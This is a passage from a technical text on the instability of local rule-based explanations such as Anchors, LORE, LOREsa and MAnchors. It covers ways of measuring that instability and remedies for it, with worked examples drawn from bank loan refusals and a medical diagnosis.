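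In *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, Bobek and Mozolewski (2026) link such cases to the Rashomon effect, in which several accounts fit the same data equally well. They point out that equally reasonable definitions of an input's neighbourhood can also lead to different rules.

Amoukou and Brunel propose reporting the share of an input's sufficient sets that contain each feature, which they call the feature's local explanatory importance. For both half-moon points it is 0.5 for X1, 0.5 for X2, 1 for Z1 and 0 for the other 99 features. The values match because the two points have the same sufficient sets, so the apparent instability disappears. Z1's value is 1 because every sufficient set contains it. At another point in the data, where X2 and Z1 suffice, X1's value is 0 because no sufficient set contains it. So if the values differ between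 two inputs, the sufficient sets themselves have changed, not just the explainer's choice among them.

The frequencies don't show which features belong together. If the bank's applicant has two sufficient sets, income with age and loan amount with time in job, each of the four features has a frequency of 0.5. The frequencies would be the same if the sets were income with loan amount and age with time in job. When there are only a few sets, listing the rules next to the frequencies is better.

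The result also depends on which sets count. Amoukou and Brunel allow either all sufficient sets or only those with the fewest features. For the lung cancer patient with five sufficient sets, three of which have only two features, the two versions differ considerably:

| Feature | Share of all five sets | Share of the three smallest sets |
|---|---|---|
| Coughing | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Smoking | 0.40 | 0.67 |
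| Fatigue | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Yellow fingers | 0.40 | 0 |
| Allergy | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Attention disorder | 0.20 | 0 |

Coughing is clearly first in one column and tied with smoking in the other. The frequencies can be unstable too. One of the five sets (coughing, fatigue and yellow fingers) had an estimated SDP of 0.9006, barely above the required 0.9. If a slightly different forest gave an estimate below 0.9 and no other set replaced this one, smoking would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 and fatigue would fall to 0.25.

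Anchors doesn't list all the valid rules, but the tester can count how often each feature appears in the rules from many re-runs. However, these counts also depend on how easily the search finds each rule. If 40 of 50 runs return Rule A and 10 return Rule B, income and age each score 0.8 and the other two features each score 0.2, although both rules may be equally good. To avoid this, the tester can collect the distinct rules, remove those that fail on a large new sample and give each remaining rule the same weight.

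Reporting the frequencies removes the arbitrary choice from the explanation. Breaking ties in a fixed order, like fixing the seed, only hides the other valid reasons from the applicant.

### When a stable rule explains nothing

Before accepting a remedy, the tester has to check that it hasn't made the rules useless, because some very poor explainers score perfectly on stability. In the table, agreement is the average Jaccard similarity of the features, with a pair of empty rules scored as 1. The other figures apply to the bank's refusals.

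| Explainer | Agreement | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty rule | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Fixes every feature at its exact value | 1 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Returns Rule A in 80% of runs and Rule B in 20% | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The third explainer has the worst agreement but is the only one that gives the applicant a usable reason. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) calls a rule like those in the second row the trivial rule. It sets the upper and lower limits on every feature to the input's own value. Every input that satisfies it gets the same prediction, but it is far too long to interpret. An explainer that returns the same broad condition for everyone, such as "income at most €100,000", fails in nearly the same way as one that returns empty rules.

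Empty rules also inflate published averages. On Attrition, the mean size of 0.82 implied that many Anchors rules were empty. An empty rule covers every employee, so these rules raised the average coverage, which was 0.74. If 40% of the rules were empty, the others covered only 57% of employees on average. The precision of 0.95 is also less impressive than it looks, since an empty rule would match it if the model predicted "stays" for 95% of employees.

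A stability score should therefore come with these figures, all calculated on the same real records for every explainer:

1. The precision of the rules, with the number of records behind each estimate.
2. The precision of the empty rule for the same prediction, which is the share of all records that get this prediction.
3. The coverage of the rules, both with and without the empty ones.
4. The share of inputs for which the explainer found no valid rule.

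The number of records matters because a narrow rule can look perfect by chance. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, give each rule a lower and an upper value for its precision. If n held-out records satisfy the rule and k of them get the prediction in question, the values are

lower = k/(n + 1), upper = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

For Rule A, with 190 refusals among 200 applicants, the two values are 0.945 and 0.950. For a rule that covers five applicants, all refused, they are 0.83 and 1. The two values are not the ends of a confidence interval. Rule A's precision has a standard error of 0.015, so an ordinary 95% interval would be about twelve times as wide as the gap between its two values.

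The same study shows that coverage can change which method scores higher. It used 12 datasets to compare Anchors with rules that an association-mining algorithm built from the Anchors conditions. On records that both sets of rules covered, the lower value was higher on average for the mined rules. When every record without an applicable rule counted as zero, the average was higher for Anchors. Both differences were statistically significant.

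### Merging several local trees

Some remedies change the explainer's overall method. LOREsa, the successor to LORE, generates several random neighbourhoods around the input (five by default), fits a decision tree to each, merges the trees into one and reads the rule off the merged tree. This reduces sampling error because a single unrepresentative neighbourhood has less influence on the result, and repeated runs disagreed less than with LORE. Using more than five trees brought no clear further gain.

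The method is slow. An explanation took 316 seconds on average, so the 20,000 explanations in the earlier test plan would take 73 days on one processor. The variant without merging still took 285 seconds, so a simpler merging step would save only about a tenth of the time. Running the work in parallel would save more.

Merging doesn't deal with several equally good explanations. The merged tree has only one path for each input, so the user sees only the reason on that path.

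### Reusing stored rules

MAnchors, the faster version of Anchors by Yu and colleagues, starts its search from a rule stored for a similar input. If the search at €1,480 happened to end at Rule B, the search at €1,482 probably would too. This only hides the variation, because an applicant's rule depends partly on which applications were explained earlier. Clearing the stored rules and explaining the inputs in a different order would reveal the variation.

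Yu and colleagues designed the method for speed and didn't test its stability. For Llama 3, the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma 2, a smaller language model, coverage on one set of texts fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to stored inputs that weren't similar enough to the new input.

Tabular data carries a further risk, because the method matches features by the numerical difference between their values. If a new applicant is 26 years old and has been in the job for 24 months, the method, taken literally, could turn a stored condition on an age of 24 into a condition on 24 months in the job.

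The speed can still help indirectly, because if explanations take half as long, the bank has time for more samples or more re-runs, which do address the cause.

### Guarantees and fixed lists of rules

Other methods guarantee robustness by construction. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* looks for short, globally consistent rules, meaning that every possible input satisfying the rule gets the same unfavourable outcome. Some methods for neural networks find a set of features whose values provably keep the prediction the same while the other features vary within a stated range.

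These guarantees remove errors in estimating precision, but they apply to the prediction, not to the choice of explanation. If two rules are guaranteed, the explainer can still give one to the applicant and the other to a noisy copy. Guaranteed rules also tend to be longer. Amoukou and Brunel argue that a guarantee without exceptions often requires many features, so they accept a probability of 0.9.

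Bobek and Mozolewski repair rules after the explainer has produced them. They look for neighbouring inputs whose rules overlap but lead to different predictions. They then find the single split that best separates the disputed records and add it to the rule that is too broad, provided that the explained input still satisfies it. This makes the rule one condition longer, and it reduced their measure of contradiction by only 10.6% on average. It would not affect the switch between Rules A and B, since both lead to "refuse".

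The bank could also choose from a fixed list of rules instead of searching for a new one each time. Amoukou and Brunel built such lists for another purpose, combining all the Sufficient Rules from the training data into a model that predicts new cases. When several rules applied, they used the most accurate one. An explainer could choose rules in the same way, without randomness, and the chosen rule would change only when an input crossed the edge of a box on the list.

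This would treat similar applicants consistently, but each would see only one of the valid reasons, and some would get none. The lists covered 78% of the test records for bicycle rentals, 81% for diabetes and 92% for breast cancer.
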